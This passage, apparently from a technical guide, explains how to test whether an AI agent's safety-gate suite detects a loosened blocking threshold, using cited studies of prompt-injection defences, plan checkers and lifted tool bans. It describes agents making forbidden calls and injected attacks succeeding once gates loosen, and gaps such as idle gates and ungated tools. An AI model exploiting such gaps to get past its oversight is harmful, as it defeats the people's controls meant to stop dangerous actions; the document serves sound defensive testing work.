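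Testing scenarios one at a time also takes many runs. By the paper's formula, each version must be run 215 times to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one scenario. Pooling the should-block cases takes far fewer runs per case.

Discarding undetected mutants as equivalent can inflate the score. Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference, and acknowledges that this may remove mutants with subtle effects. If a suite detects six of ten loosened thresholds, it scores 60%, but the score rises to 100% if the tester discards the other four because they seemed to have no effect. With a threshold, the tester can check whether any action could score in the band between the old and new values instead of presuming equivalence.

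*AgentAssay* has not yet shown that its mutation testing works in practice. It reports no measured mutation scores, and Bhardwaj says the experiments with deliberate faults are still in preparation. It also reports experiments in which the pass rate stayed at 100%. In these, a method based on patterns in the agent's behaviour detected changes 86% of the time, while pass-or-fail testing detected none because there was no fall in the pass rate to detect.

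### Cases that flip together

The tests so far treat every case as separate evidence. Many suites contain near-duplicates, because people and language models write new cases by rewording old ones. If six cases ask the agent to delete the same database in slightly different words, the agent's actions will probably get similar scores, and the six results will probably flip together.

Suppose the 120 should-block cases in the example are 20 situations, each worded six ways, and the 18 losses are all the versions of three situations. The fall is still 15 points. But because only three of 20 situations changed, the interval, which was roughly 9 to 21 points, widens to roughly −1 to 31. The exact p-value rises from 0.000008 to 0.25.

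The remedy is to draw whole groups of related cases in the bootstrap. Kotawala shows that this can change conclusions even on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to resolve, and the count rose to six after allowing for the fact that questions in the same subject tend to behave alike. Yadav's generated suite has three scenarios for each requirement in the airline's policy, but the bootstrap drew them individually, so its intervals may be too narrow.

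Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates the effect of this kind of overlap on a related problem, deciding which newly trained models to release. The developer releases a model only if it passes every test, and wants 99% of the released models to be good. Under one set of assumed error rates, this takes eight tests if their errors are independent, 74 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. With 5,182 tests, the developer would also reject more than nine in ten good models. These figures come from a mathematical model and don't convert into a number of test cases for a gate, but they suggest that a few different situations may be more useful than a long list of rewordings.

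In a deterministic system, one flip proves that the suite reacts to the loosening, even if the suite contains near-duplicates. But near-duplicates make that result less robust. If all 18 losses come from three situations, a small change in the scoring model could move all of them out of the band at once.

### Trying out the rule before using it

A rule can be impossible to meet, as Zhu and Zhang found. They planned to study how well a model can judge unfinished solutions, and before starting they required its rankings to be stable. One rule required a correlation of 0.90 between repeated rankings, and the result was 0.40. Another required 99% of the rankings to be identical the next day, and 78% were. They made 52,988 requests in all and never began the planned study. A pilot that cost three yuan later showed that the 99% requirement had been unattainable from the start.

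They now recommend measuring the noise in a small pilot, simulating the rule on a healthy and a degraded system, and committing to the rule only if it distinguishes the two. A good rule should pass the healthy system at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%.

The tester can simulate the rule with the threshold unchanged and with the predicted flips added. The rule should report a detection in at most 10% of the unchanged runs and at least 90% of the loosened ones. Suppose that in a pilot of the example, two runs of the same setup disagree on eight of the 120 should-block cases, with an average of four losses and four gains. If losses and gains vary independently from run to run, and the loosening adds the predicted nine or 18 losses, three possible rules would perform as follows.

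| Required net loss of should-block passes | Detections with τ unchanged | With τ at 0.75 | With τ at 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 cases (2.5 points) | 18% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 cases (4.2 points) | 5% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 12 cases (10 points) | Under 1% | 18% | 99% |

When nothing has changed, the 2.5-point rule still reports a detection in nearly one in five runs. The 10-point rule hardly ever does that, but it usually misses the loosening to 0.75. Only the rule that requires five cases meets both standards. That rule would be a poor choice for a noisier agent, or for a suite in which the same cases tend to flip together. The simulation should therefore use the verdicts from the pilot and keep related cases in groups.

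The pilot runs are used to choose the rule, so they can't also count as evidence in the test. If no rule meets both standards, the tester can run each case more times, add different should-block cases to the band, or accept that the suite can detect only a larger loosening.

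## Finding out why the pass rate did not fall

A flat pass rate can come from the test set-up, the gate, the rest of the system, the cases or the checker, and each cause needs a different fix. The tester can tell them apart by tracing individual cases from the threshold setting to the final verdict to find where the loosened run stops differing from the baseline.

Mutation testing's conditions for detecting a fault suggest an order in which to look for the cause. The action has to reach the comparison, and its score has to be one that the original threshold blocks and the loosened one allows. The changed decision then has to affect the result, and the checker has to record a failure.

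### Where the two runs stop differing

For each should-block case, the tester compares the log entries from the baseline and loosened runs in order: the threshold in use, the score, the gate's decision, the actions carried out and the verdict. The cause lies just after the last entry that differs between the two runs.

In the 200-case example, raising τ from 0.70 to 0.80 should cause 18 should-block cases that passed before to fail. Suppose all 18 still pass. The log shows that the gate allowed all 18 actions in the loosened run, but the record of calls contains only six of them. Something after the gate stopped the other 12, and the checker wrongly passed the six that went through. Repairing the checker alone would therefore reduce the number of passes by six, not 18.

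Three quick checks narrow the search before anyone reads individual logs. The activation probe shows whether the gate is using the new value. Counting should-block and should-allow passes separately shows whether gains have cancelled losses. The gate-off run then separates most of the remaining causes:

- If the should-block pass rate falls with the gate off but not at 0.80, some cases do depend on the gate and the checker can fail them. The likeliest explanation is that no case scores between 0.70 and 0.80.
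- If it stays flat even with the gate off, either the cases never reach the gate, something else produces the same outcome, or the checker doesn't look at the outcome.

A setting can also load correctly and do nothing, like LiteLLM's storage time. Bhardwaj and colleagues found such a setting in their own software, which lets an AI agent retry a task until a separate check accepts the result. All 69 task definitions in their catalogue included a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and saved it in the record, but compared it with the clock only between attempts. In one task with a 120-second limit, a single attempt ran for over 300 seconds until an unrelated default stopped it.

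No test had exposed the missing enforcement, because the demonstration program used in the tests finished an attempt in about 0.4 seconds. Doubling the limit would have changed no results, both because the limit wasn't enforced and because the program never came near it. The missing enforcement also hid limits that were too short. Of the 69 tasks, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds for one. Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask of every declared limit which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. For a safety gate, the gate-off run provides this check.

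### Cases that never reach the gate

If the log has no score for a should-block case, the gate never judged it. The agent may have declined the request, as in the suite of blatant requests, or an earlier safeguard may have stopped it.

The gate may also fail to run on the cases that matter most. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined automatic checks on an AI agent that builds interactive software on request. Some checks read only the source code, while others open the finished build in a browser and test it. Xu counted a build as broken if a separate AI judge rejected it or a user reported that it didn't work.

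Across four runs, the system skipped browser checks on 144 of 895 broken builds but on only one of 972 acceptable ones. (The runs may share some builds.) It recorded each skipped check as a pass, with the reason that the build was unsafe to probe. So no check that needed a working build could catch more than about 84% of the broken ones, whatever its design or threshold.

A safety gate can have the same fault if its scoring model times out or crashes on unusual actions. The gates added to a customer service agent in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) let an action through if the gate's own code raises an error. A should-block case that triggers such an error usually fails at baseline. If the gate instead blocks the action on an error, the case passes at every threshold. In both designs, moving τ does not change the result, so the case cannot lower the pass rate.

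To remedy this, Xu proposes recording whether each check fired, ran without firing, or did not run. The tester can then count only the should-block cases with a real score when predicting how far the pass rate will fall.

### Cases outside the band

If the log includes scores, it shows whether any lie between the old and new thresholds. If none do, loosening the threshold could not have changed a decision, and the suite needs should-block cases that score just above τ.

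A gate that blocks nothing at its normal threshold is an extreme example. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for groups of AI agents that pass text to one another. Gates at six points compare each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and block the text if the highest similarity is 0.60 or more. At 0.60, neither the gate in front of the verifier, which checks the agents' answers, nor the gate in front of the model that writes the final reply blocked anything. Raising either gate's threshold therefore can't release any text.

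(It could still have a small effect. ChannelGuard shortens a text to two sentences if it scores between 70% of the threshold and the threshold itself. With the threshold at 0.60 this range starts at 0.42, and at 0.80 it starts at 0.56, so a text that scores 0.50 would now pass in full.)

Those two gates may be idle because earlier gates stop the attacks, or because the attacks no longer resemble the listed phrases by the time the text reaches them. A tester can find out which by switching off the earlier gates in the isolated copy and checking the scores at the later two. If those scores rise above 0.60, the later gates are backups for the earlier ones, and the suite can test them only with the earlier gates off.

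### Another layer with the same effect

Sometimes the log shows that the gate changed its decision from block to allow, but the dangerous outcome still didn't happen. ChannelGuard's threshold sweep shows how much this can hide the effect of a loosened threshold. Hossain and colleagues put malicious instructions in the user's request and raised the threshold on all the gates together. They used two local models, Qwen and Llama, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which ran on Microsoft Azure behind a content filter. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 30, with the number of runs the gates blocked in brackets.

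| Threshold | GPT-5 with Azure's filter | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.600 (default) | 2 (17) | 1 (26) | 3 (25) |
| 0.700 | 3 (10) | 9 (13) | 10 (14) |
| 0.775 | 4 (0) | 18 (4) | 17 (4) |
| 0.835 | 5 (0) | 23 (0) | 21 (0) |

The gates blocked nothing on any model at 0.835. As a result, 22 more attacks succeeded on Qwen and 18 more on Llama, but only three more on GPT-5, where the gates had been blocking 17 runs. Even those three may be noise, since five attacks succeeded on GPT-5 at the default threshold in the main experiment. A team that tested only with GPT-5 might conclude that its attacks don't test the threshold, even though the same attacks clearly reveal the loosening on the other two models.

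To confirm that a second layer is responsible, the tester repeats both runs with that layer switched off in the isolated copy. If the pass rate now falls with the loosened threshold, the second layer was masking the change. If a provider's filter can't be switched off, the tester can run the cases on another model instead, but this is a rougher test because models also differ in how readily they follow malicious instructions.

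Logging which layer stopped each attack also helps. Hossain and colleagues did this for 90 attacks hidden in tool results and stored memory. None succeeded on GPT-5, with or without ChannelGuard. Without ChannelGuard, Azure's filter stopped 54 and the model resisted 36. With ChannelGuard, its gates stopped 32, the filter stopped 22 and the model resisted 36. On Llama, the model resisted all 90 without ChannelGuard, and the gates stopped all 90 with it. Hossain and colleagues call protection from the model or provider "borrowed safety" because it may disappear when a team changes either one.

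Such a log records which layer acted first, but the system may not have needed that layer. ChannelGuard's gates get credit for 90 blocks on Llama, although Llama resisted all of those attacks on its own.

The second layer may be the tool itself. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on two parts of τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark that Yadav also used. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even if company policy forbids it. The retail tools enforce many of the rules themselves, so a forbidden cancellation returns an error and changes nothing. Adding gates raised the airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them, a difference that could be chance. If the tool is the second layer, the log should show an allowed call followed by an error from the tool.

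### Blocks that make no difference to the result

A gate can correctly block an action without changing the final result. Reddy and colleagues audited five candidate gates for the airline agent, comparing each blocked action with the benchmark's correct solution. They also removed one gate at a time from the set of five and measured the change in task success.

| What the gate checks | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
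| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the booking can be cancelled | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Whether the agent read the record first | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy rules | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Only removing the cancellation gate lowered success. (These gates apply rules rather than a score, so removing one corresponds to a gate-off run. The paper gives no units or intervals for the changes, and the smaller ones may be noise.)

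The baggage gate result makes sense, since 40 of the gate's 42 blocks were wrong. The passenger gate result is more puzzling, because all nine of that gate's blocks were correct. One likely reason is that the benchmark grades the finished task, and stopping a forbidden action doesn't finish it. On one task, a gate repeatedly refused the agent's actions, and all five attempts failed. Removing a gate can't lower the success rate on runs that fail with or without it.

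A suite meant to test the gate should therefore check whether the agent took the forbidden action, separately from whether it completed the task. Removing the passenger gate could then increase the number of forbidden actions recorded, even if the success rate stayed the same.

Another case is Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), in which a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each new target took effect, a gate copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked the result against nine safety limits. If the result broke any limit, the gate blocked the target and substituted the last one it had accepted.

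In 221 of the 590 blocks, the substitute was identical to the blocked target. One disturbance, a 10% rise in feed concentration, produced 110 blocks in 120 decisions under normal operating conditions, and the substitute was identical in all 110. The control error was the same with and without the gate in every run. Loosening a limit enough to release those targets would change the log but not what happens in the column. The tester can recognize such cases by comparing the action the system took after the block with the action it would have taken without the block.

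### Two readings of a flat threshold sweep

The hardest flat results to interpret are those where the threshold changes the system's response, but the score treats both responses as correct. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, report a clear example. NEXUS checks an agent's whole plan before it runs. It applies nine fixed rules, searches the details of each step for things like passwords, and has a small statistical model estimate the risk from 0 to 1. It then works down this list:

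1. Two or more critical violations: block the plan.
2. One critical violation: block the plan if the risk is at least 0.75, otherwise ask the user to confirm it.
3. Only less serious violations: ask the user to confirm the plan or send it back for revision, depending on the severity.
4. No violations: ask the user to confirm the plan if the risk is at least 0.70, otherwise allow it.

The researchers tried a grid of values for the two thresholds. They report that the share of unsafe plans caught stayed at 94.2% throughout, and that the share of safe plans wrongly stopped didn't change either. The same was true of F1, a single figure that combines how many unsafe plans a system catches with how many of its alarms are right. (The paper's table shows F1 moving slightly, from 0.949 to 0.953, at the strictest settings.)

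Under these measures, a plan counts as caught unless NEXUS allows it outright. Raising the first threshold only turns blocks into requests for confirmation, so it can't affect the measures. Raising the second can affect them only if an unsafe plan breaks no rule and has a risk score in the band.

The threshold's effect does show up under a stricter grade, which counts whether NEXUS gave the correct one of the four responses. NEXUS did so for 36.7% of the 128 test plans without the risk score and 64.1% with it. The difference is 35 plans for which the score correctly changed a request for confirmation into a block. Setting the first threshold too high for any plan to reach would undo all 35 changes. The stricter grade would fall by 27 points, while the share of unsafe plans caught would stay at 94.2%.

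Hossain and colleagues take the flat result to mean that operators can move the thresholds to suit their preferences "without compromising safety guarantees". They reason that the rules and the search for sensitive details fire on every unsafe plan. They add that a set with more medium-risk plans could change which thresholds work best.

The other possible explanation is that the benchmark can't test whether the second threshold protects anyone, because the band contains no unsafe plan that only the risk score would catch. The researchers generated the plans from nine templates. The rules cover those templates well but not completely, since NEXUS allowed six of the 103 unsafe plans.

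Both readings fit the sweep. It shows that the rules determine most of the outcomes on these plans, but a live agent may propose dangerous plans that break no rule. The researchers' second benchmark, 200 plans written without the rules' vocabulary, suggests that such plans aren't hard to find. NEXUS allowed six of the 71 plans it should have blocked and 15 of the 40 it should have sent back. Repeating the sweep on plans like these would test the second threshold much better.

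Switching off the rules would also help. With neither the rules nor the search for details, the risk score alone caught 39 of the 103 unsafe plans (37.9%) at a threshold of 0.70. Raising the threshold far enough would release all 39, so the share of unsafe plans caught would fall.

The value of the first threshold depends on how users handle requests for confirmation. If they read each request carefully, a confirmation may protect them nearly as well as a block, but if they approve everything, loosening the threshold from block to confirm has the same result as allowing the plan. The suite can't distinguish these two situations unless it has a separate expected outcome for each response.

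### Checkers that pass without looking

If the record contains the dangerous action and the case still passes, the fault is in the checker. Software researchers call code pseudo-tested if a test suite runs it but no test fails when it is removed. A gate is in the same position if the checker can't detect the dangerous actions the gate should block.

A common reason the pass rate does not fall is that some tests are vacuous, meaning they can pass without examining anything. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests among the 2,811 test functions in their own software. All 14 checked every item in a collection without first confirming that the collection had any. One was a security test meant to confirm that no tool accepts a file path. It still passed when the researchers replaced the code that registers the tools with code that does nothing, because there were no tools left to check.

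Tests that pass without checking anything are easy to miss because each line looks right. The researchers' first scanner found tests that make their checks inside a loop, which never runs if the collection is empty. It missed tests that list the bad items and then check that the list is empty. Those tests also pass if the collection is empty. One author spent a day removing this fault from other code and wrote a new example of it the same day.

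The equivalent in a loosening test is a checker that passes a case if the record contains no dangerous call. If the stand-in for the payment service fails to write to the record, the file is empty and the checker passes the case at every threshold. To fix this, the checker can pass a should-block case only if the record shows that the agent proposed the action and that some part of the system stopped it.

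The tester should also put dangerous outcomes into the record by hand and confirm that the checker fails them. A single example isn't enough, judging by a detector Xu tested that was meant to catch builds showing only a blank screen. It caught none of the 90 builds that human reviewers had labelled as blank.

The detector checked a few points on the screen and reported a blank only if they all had nearly the same colour. A different threshold probably would not have fixed it, because it needed to measure something else. Xu tried the average brightness of the whole screen, the kind of property the detector approximates, and it barely separated blank builds from working ones.

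Stand-ins can mislead the checker too. Bhardwaj and colleagues' installer test always passed because the fake system it ran on accepted an installation that many real systems refuse. In a loosening test, a fake tool can hide a fall in the pass rate by rejecting a dangerous call that the live tool would carry out, or exaggerate the fall by accepting one that the live tool would reject.

### Checkers that use the gate's own threshold

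A circular checker takes its expected answers from the gate it is checking, for example by reading the threshold τ from the same settings file. If the gate blocks an action with score s when s ≥ τ, and the checker uses the same rule to decide which actions should be blocked, the two agree for every score and every τ. Loosening the threshold therefore cannot lower the pass rate.

A circular checker can look like an empty band. If the tester turns the gate off by replacing its decision with "allow" and leaves τ at 0.70, the expected outcomes still include blocks, so the pass rate falls. But the pass rate stays flat at every loosened threshold, just as it would if no case scored in the band. To tell the two causes apart, the tester compares the expected outcomes in the baseline and loosened runs. These should be identical, but with a circular checker they change with τ.

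Rosenthal's distillation study shows that a circular result can look impressive. The gate intercepted unsafe proposals at a rate of 1.000, with no mismatch in 1,839 proposals. But the label "unsafe" came from the gate's own logged safety margins, and the same rule determined both the gate's decision and the label. Under that rule, a proposal was unsafe if any margin fell below zero by more than a tolerance of 0.000001. Rosenthal calls this "an audit of log consistency rather than an independent oracle" and doesn't claim it as a success.

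The interception rate can't reveal a loosened tolerance if the gate and the label both use it. In one set of the study's operating conditions, the gate blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs because it broke a purity limit by 0.000483. If someone raised the tolerance to 0.001 for both the gate and the label, the gate would let those 50 proposals through, they would be labeled safe, and the interception rate would still be 1.000.

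The label also can't reveal mistakes that the gate was already making. Under some conditions, the language model gradually stopped maintaining the required purity and followed the column as it drifted. The gate accepted each early step because it looked safe for the next 30 minutes, but the whole sequence led out of the safe range. A label based on where the column ended up could count those early decisions as misses.

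Giving the checker its own fixed copy of the original threshold solves only part of the problem. The checker would detect the change to 0.80, because it would still require a block at 0.75. But this would show only that the gate no longer uses 0.70. If the scoring model gives a dangerous action 0.20, both the gate and the checker would treat it as harmless. Someone should write down the expected outcome without looking at the score, based on what the action does, such as deleting live data.

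Circularity can be harder to spot when the checker uses the gate's data to choose what to examine. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check for invented legal citations that built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, then compared each match with the same list. It passed a made-up case because the search couldn't find a citation to a report that wasn't on the list. A suite has the same weakness if its should-block cases come from the actions that the current gate blocks, because it will contain nothing that the gate already misses.

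### A gate that blocks almost everything

A faulty scoring model that gives every action the same score can also keep the pass rate flat. If that score is 0.95 instead of the 0.75 in the earlier example, the gate blocks everything at thresholds of both 0.70 and 0.80, so all the should-block cases pass both times.

Once again, the should-allow cases expose the fault by failing at baseline. A convenient measure is the one that Xu used to decide which checks deserved the power to stop a release:

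J = share of bad cases blocked − share of good cases blocked

J is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for a gate that blocks everything or nothing. Three of the 13 checks that Xu studied fired on 96% to 100% of both broken and acceptable builds. One of these fired on 174 of 175 broken builds and on all 175 acceptable ones, so its alarms barely helped to tell the two apart. Three other checks never fired.

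The best of the 13 fired on 63 of 235 broken builds and 15 of 315 acceptable ones, for a J of 0.22. Only two checks clearly separated the groups after Xu corrected for the number of comparisons. (The study covers one deployed system over a short period, and a check may detect a real fault that simply doesn't affect whether the judge or a user rejects the build.)

A tester can calculate J from the baseline run, before loosening anything. If J is close to zero, the tester should repair the score before working on the suite, because no threshold will make the gate useful. The tester should also calculate J for each kind of danger, because a score that works for payments may give every file deletion the same value.

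The table lists the causes in the order in which it is easiest to check them.

| Cause | Telling observation | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gate ignores the new value | A fixed score between the old and new thresholds still gets a block | Correct the configuration and rerun |
| Gains cancel losses | Should-block passes fall while the overall pass rate stays level | Report the two kinds of case separately |
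| The score doesn't separate dangerous actions from harmless ones | At baseline, the gate blocks similar shares of should-block and should-allow cases | Repair or replace the scoring model |
| No case reaches the gate | The log has no scores for the should-block cases | Write cases in which the agent proposes the action, and record "did not run" separately |
| No case scores in the band | The log has scores, but none between the old and new thresholds | Add should-block cases that score just above τ |
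| Another layer stops the action | The gate's decision changes to "allow", but the action never takes effect | Record which layer acted, and rerun with that layer off in the isolated copy |
| Blocking and allowing lead to the same result | The decision changes, but the final state or task result is the same | Check for the forbidden action itself, and use cases in which a block matters |
| The checker doesn't look at the outcome | The record contains the dangerous action, but the case passes | Require evidence before a pass, and try the checker on known dangerous outcomes |
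| The checker uses the gate's threshold | The expected outcomes change when τ changes | Fix the expected outcomes in advance, from what each action does |

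## What the result says about the suite's coverage

When the pass rate falls as predicted, the tester learns that the suite contains should-block cases that score between the old and new thresholds, that those cases reach the gate, and that the checker fails them when the action goes through. It is easy to infer more than this from the result.

### What a detected loosening supports

A suite can detect a loosened threshold even if its cases aren't spread across the band. In the 200-case example, raising τ from 0.70 to 0.80 reduces should-block passes by 18. If all 18 cases scored 0.79, the drop would be the same, but the suite would miss a change to 0.75. To check the spread, the tester has to count the cases that flip between each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

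Detecting one loosened threshold is also no evidence that the suite tests the gate's other settings. SafeHarbor, for instance, has one threshold for similarity and another for harm, and a suite could test the first thoroughly without containing any case that depends on the second.

Some dangerous actions never pass through the gate. An agent that can't delete a folder with the gated file tool may be able to delete it by running a script, if the script tool has no gate. A suite can detect every loosening on the ladder without including any such case.

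The test can't reveal dangers that the scoring model underrates. If the model gives a dangerous action a low score and the suite has no case for it, the results won't change when the gate lets the action through.

The size of the fall also doesn't show how often a live agent would propose a dangerous action in the band. The team needs logs of live traffic to find that out.

### How often ordinary suites detect a lifted ban

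Suites that test whether agents do their jobs can easily miss a loosened safety rule. Kahani and Bagherzadeh measured this in ten multi-agent workflows, in which agents with their own tools pass requests to one another. In one workflow, a triage agent sends customers either to an agent that changes seat bookings or to one that answers common questions and is forbidden to change bookings.

The researchers planted 14 kinds of fault, such as removing a handover between two agents, making a tool return errors or lifting a ban on a tool. They tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 agent runs, repeating each test three times and taking a majority vote.

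The comparison covers four suites. Three imitate common practice: a developer's quick check of the agents near the entry point, a task-success suite with one or two tests per agent, and a random tenth of all possible tests. The fourth contains all 403 possible tests, one for each agent, permitted tool, handover and ban. Of these, 248 test bans by trying to make an agent use a tool it is forbidden to use.

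| Suite | Structural changes detected (of 983) | Faults detected by a forbidden call (of 177) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's quick check | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| Task-success suite | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| Random tenth | 48.8% | 40.1% |
| All possible tests | 100% | 100% |

In the first column, a mutant counts as detected if the agents use different tools, make different handovers or run into different bans. In the second, it counts only if an agent successfully makes a call that the original workflow forbids. The second criterion is the closer match for a loosened safety gate, and under it even the best of the three ordinary suites missed 78 of the 177 mutants.

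The full suite scored 100% because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that at least one relevant test in that suite could detect. For example, they lifted 126 bans but excluded ten of those changes from the second column because the ten never led to a forbidden call. The full suite is a reference for measuring what the other suites miss, and its score doesn't show that 403 tests would find every fault.

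The ordinary suites did worst on a planted fault that deletes a tool from an agent's forbidden list without adding it to the allowed list. This fault sounds more dangerous than it is, because the agent still can't use the tool. Lifting a ban, by contrast, moves the tool to the allowed list, so the agent can use it. By a measure that counts any change in the agents' steps or in whether they complete the task, the ordinary suites detected only 19% to 28% of the deleted entries, compared with 49% to 62% of the lifted bans.

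In places, Kahani and Bagherzadeh describe the deleted entries as giving agents more power, which contradicts their definition. None of the 126 mutants of this kind led to a forbidden call. The equivalent for a threshold would be a gate that still blocks at 0.70 but no longer logs its blocks. A suite that misses this change has a gap in its logging checks, but no dangerous action has gotten through.

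Lifted bans are hard to detect because they have no visible effect until an agent tries the forbidden action. When the researchers allowed the question-answering agent to change bookings, it did so only some of the time unless a test pushed it to. They note that if a model never took a forbidden action unprompted, the ordinary suites would detect none of these faults. Switching to a better-behaved model could therefore make a suite worse at testing the rules that constrain the model.

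(The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study used one model, gpt-4.1-mini, the three ordinary suites are the researchers' own approximations of common practice, and the suites differ several-fold in size.)

### Adding borderline cases

A should-block case that scores just above τ is the threshold equivalent of asking for a forbidden action. In the 200-case example, only three of the 120 should-block cases score between 0.70 and 0.72, so a rule that requires a five-point fall misses a loosening to 0.72.

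Suppose the team adds 15 should-block cases with scores from 0.70 to below 0.72, and all of them pass at baseline. Loosening the threshold to 0.72 then changes 18 of the 135 cases from pass to fail, which lowers the pass rate by 13.3 points. The detection limit drops from 0.05 to 0.02.

| τ | Passes lost before (of 120) | Passes lost after (of 135) | Fall after, in points | Losses added since the previous threshold, after |
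| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | 3 | 18 | 13.3 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 24 | 17.8 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 33 | 24.4 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 59 | 43.7 | 26 |

The new cases increase the fall at every threshold (last column), because any larger loosening releases them too. At 0.80, the fall grows from 15 points to 24.4, although the suite has no more cases between 0.72 and 0.80 than before.

The log of live actions that the gate blocked with scores in this range is a good source of borderline cases. A reviewer should label these actions from the policy, without seeing their scores. If the team labels an action "block" because it scored 0.71, the suite will count any increase in τ that lets the action through as a failure, even if the increase corrects an overcautious gate.

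Some of the logged actions will turn out to be harmless and belong in the suite as should-allow cases. If the reviewer finds hardly any dangerous actions in the range, loosening τ to 0.72 may do little damage, and the team can spend its time on a different part of the scale.

The new cases also depend on the current scoring model. Suppose a new model rates every action 0.03 higher. The 15 cases now score from 0.73 to below 0.75, so they pass with τ at either 0.70 or 0.72. The suite has lost most of its ability to detect the small loosening, and no test has failed. If the new model rates every action 0.03 lower, all 15 cases fail at baseline and the team finds out immediately. Because the tests don't reveal an upward shift, the team should rescore the cases and count those in each range whenever it changes the model.

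The repair also makes the pass rate less representative of ordinary use, because it raises the share of should-block cases scoring between 0.70 and 0.72 from 2.5% to 13.3%. If only one in 200 dangerous live actions scores in that range, loosening τ to 0.72 would let through another 0.5% of them, far less than the drop in the suite's pass rate.

The team can keep the 15 cases in their own group and report its pass rate separately, so that a fall isn't hidden by changes in unrelated cases, as it was in Yadav's suite totals.

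### When the repair fits only the planted fault

A team that adds cases for one particular loosening will naturally detect that loosening afterwards. *TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both the value and the limits of such a repair. Its software uses language models to turn written access policies into a graph of who may do what with which records, then runs automatic checks on the graph.

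To test the checks, the researchers planted eight kinds of fault in graphs built from four sets of documents. One kind adds a permission that no sentence in the policy supports. In the original experiment, the checks detected none of the 60 such faults in two of the sets. The checks worked from the policy's sentences, so they never examined permissions that no sentence supported.

The researchers added a rule that every permission and prohibition must list the sentences it came from. The checks then detected 100% of the unsupported permissions, up from 0%. The researchers confirmed that the rule caused this increase by switching it off and on with the same graphs. The rule raised no false alarms on the unaltered graphs. Across all eight kinds of fault, the checks detected 915 of 918 mutants, up from 855.

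But each planted permission had an empty list of source sentences, which is what the new rule checks for. A real translation error would normally have a source sentence. Habib and colleagues recognized this problem and planted four more kinds of fault, based on errors their software had actually made. These faults kept their source sentences.

The checks detected 97% to 99% of the mutants in three of these kinds but only 11 of 120 (9.2%) in the fourth. In the fourth kind, a permission meant for one field, such as a patient's ID, applies to the whole patient record. A user with that permission could perform the same operation on the patient's password and security question. The graph looks valid because permissions for whole records are normal, and only the original sentence shows that this one is too broad.

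A further check compared each permission with its source sentence and flagged the permission if the sentence named a more specific field. In a trial, it caught 114 of the 120 faults and sent 2.3% to 5.3% of the sound permissions to a person for review.

The 15 borderline cases have the same weakness as the rule about source sentences. The team chose them because they flip when τ goes to 0.72, so a rerun at 0.72 confirms little more than that the cases work. If all 15 involve deleting files, the suite may still miss a fault that affects payments. In the isolated copy, the tester could lower only the payment scores by 0.02 and see whether any should-block case fails. It would also help if someone wrote dangerous cases from the policy without seeing any scores, and the tester then checked how many fall just above τ.

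### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A common objection to mutation testing is that a suite may detect planted faults well but real ones poorly. The evidence from ordinary software is fairly encouraging, with some large exceptions.

Andrews (2005) used programs with known faults and extensive sets of tests. Automatically generated mutants were similar to the real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A suite judged only on hand-planted faults may therefore look worse than it is.

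The larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), covered 357 real faults in five open-source Java programs and used 230,000 mutants. For each fault, the researchers compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposes the fault, to see whether the extra test also detected more mutants. If it did, the fault was coupled to the mutants, meaning a suite that detects those mutants would also detect the fault.

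Just and colleagues found a link to mutants for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no link to mutants. Suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after they allowed for how much of the code each suite ran.

The link looks weaker when starting from the mutants, because most of them don't resemble a particular real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, although about 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

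At Google, developers see undetected mutants when they submit code for review. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied almost 15 million mutants produced there over six years in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it, and the fewer new mutants escaped those tests. The tests therefore also caught mutants they weren't written to catch.

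Petrović and colleagues also examined high-priority faults that Google had already fixed. Their data suggest that mutation testing would have shown developers an undetected mutant in the change that introduced the fault, and that the tests added with the fix detect that mutant. (Two of the four authors worked at Google, and the study was not a fully randomized experiment.)

A more technical objection is that larger suites detect more faults of every kind. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research in which mutation scores correlate weakly with real faults once suite size is held constant. It also notes that suite size can't explain a difference between two runs of the same suite. The same is true of a loosening test, which runs the same cases at both thresholds.

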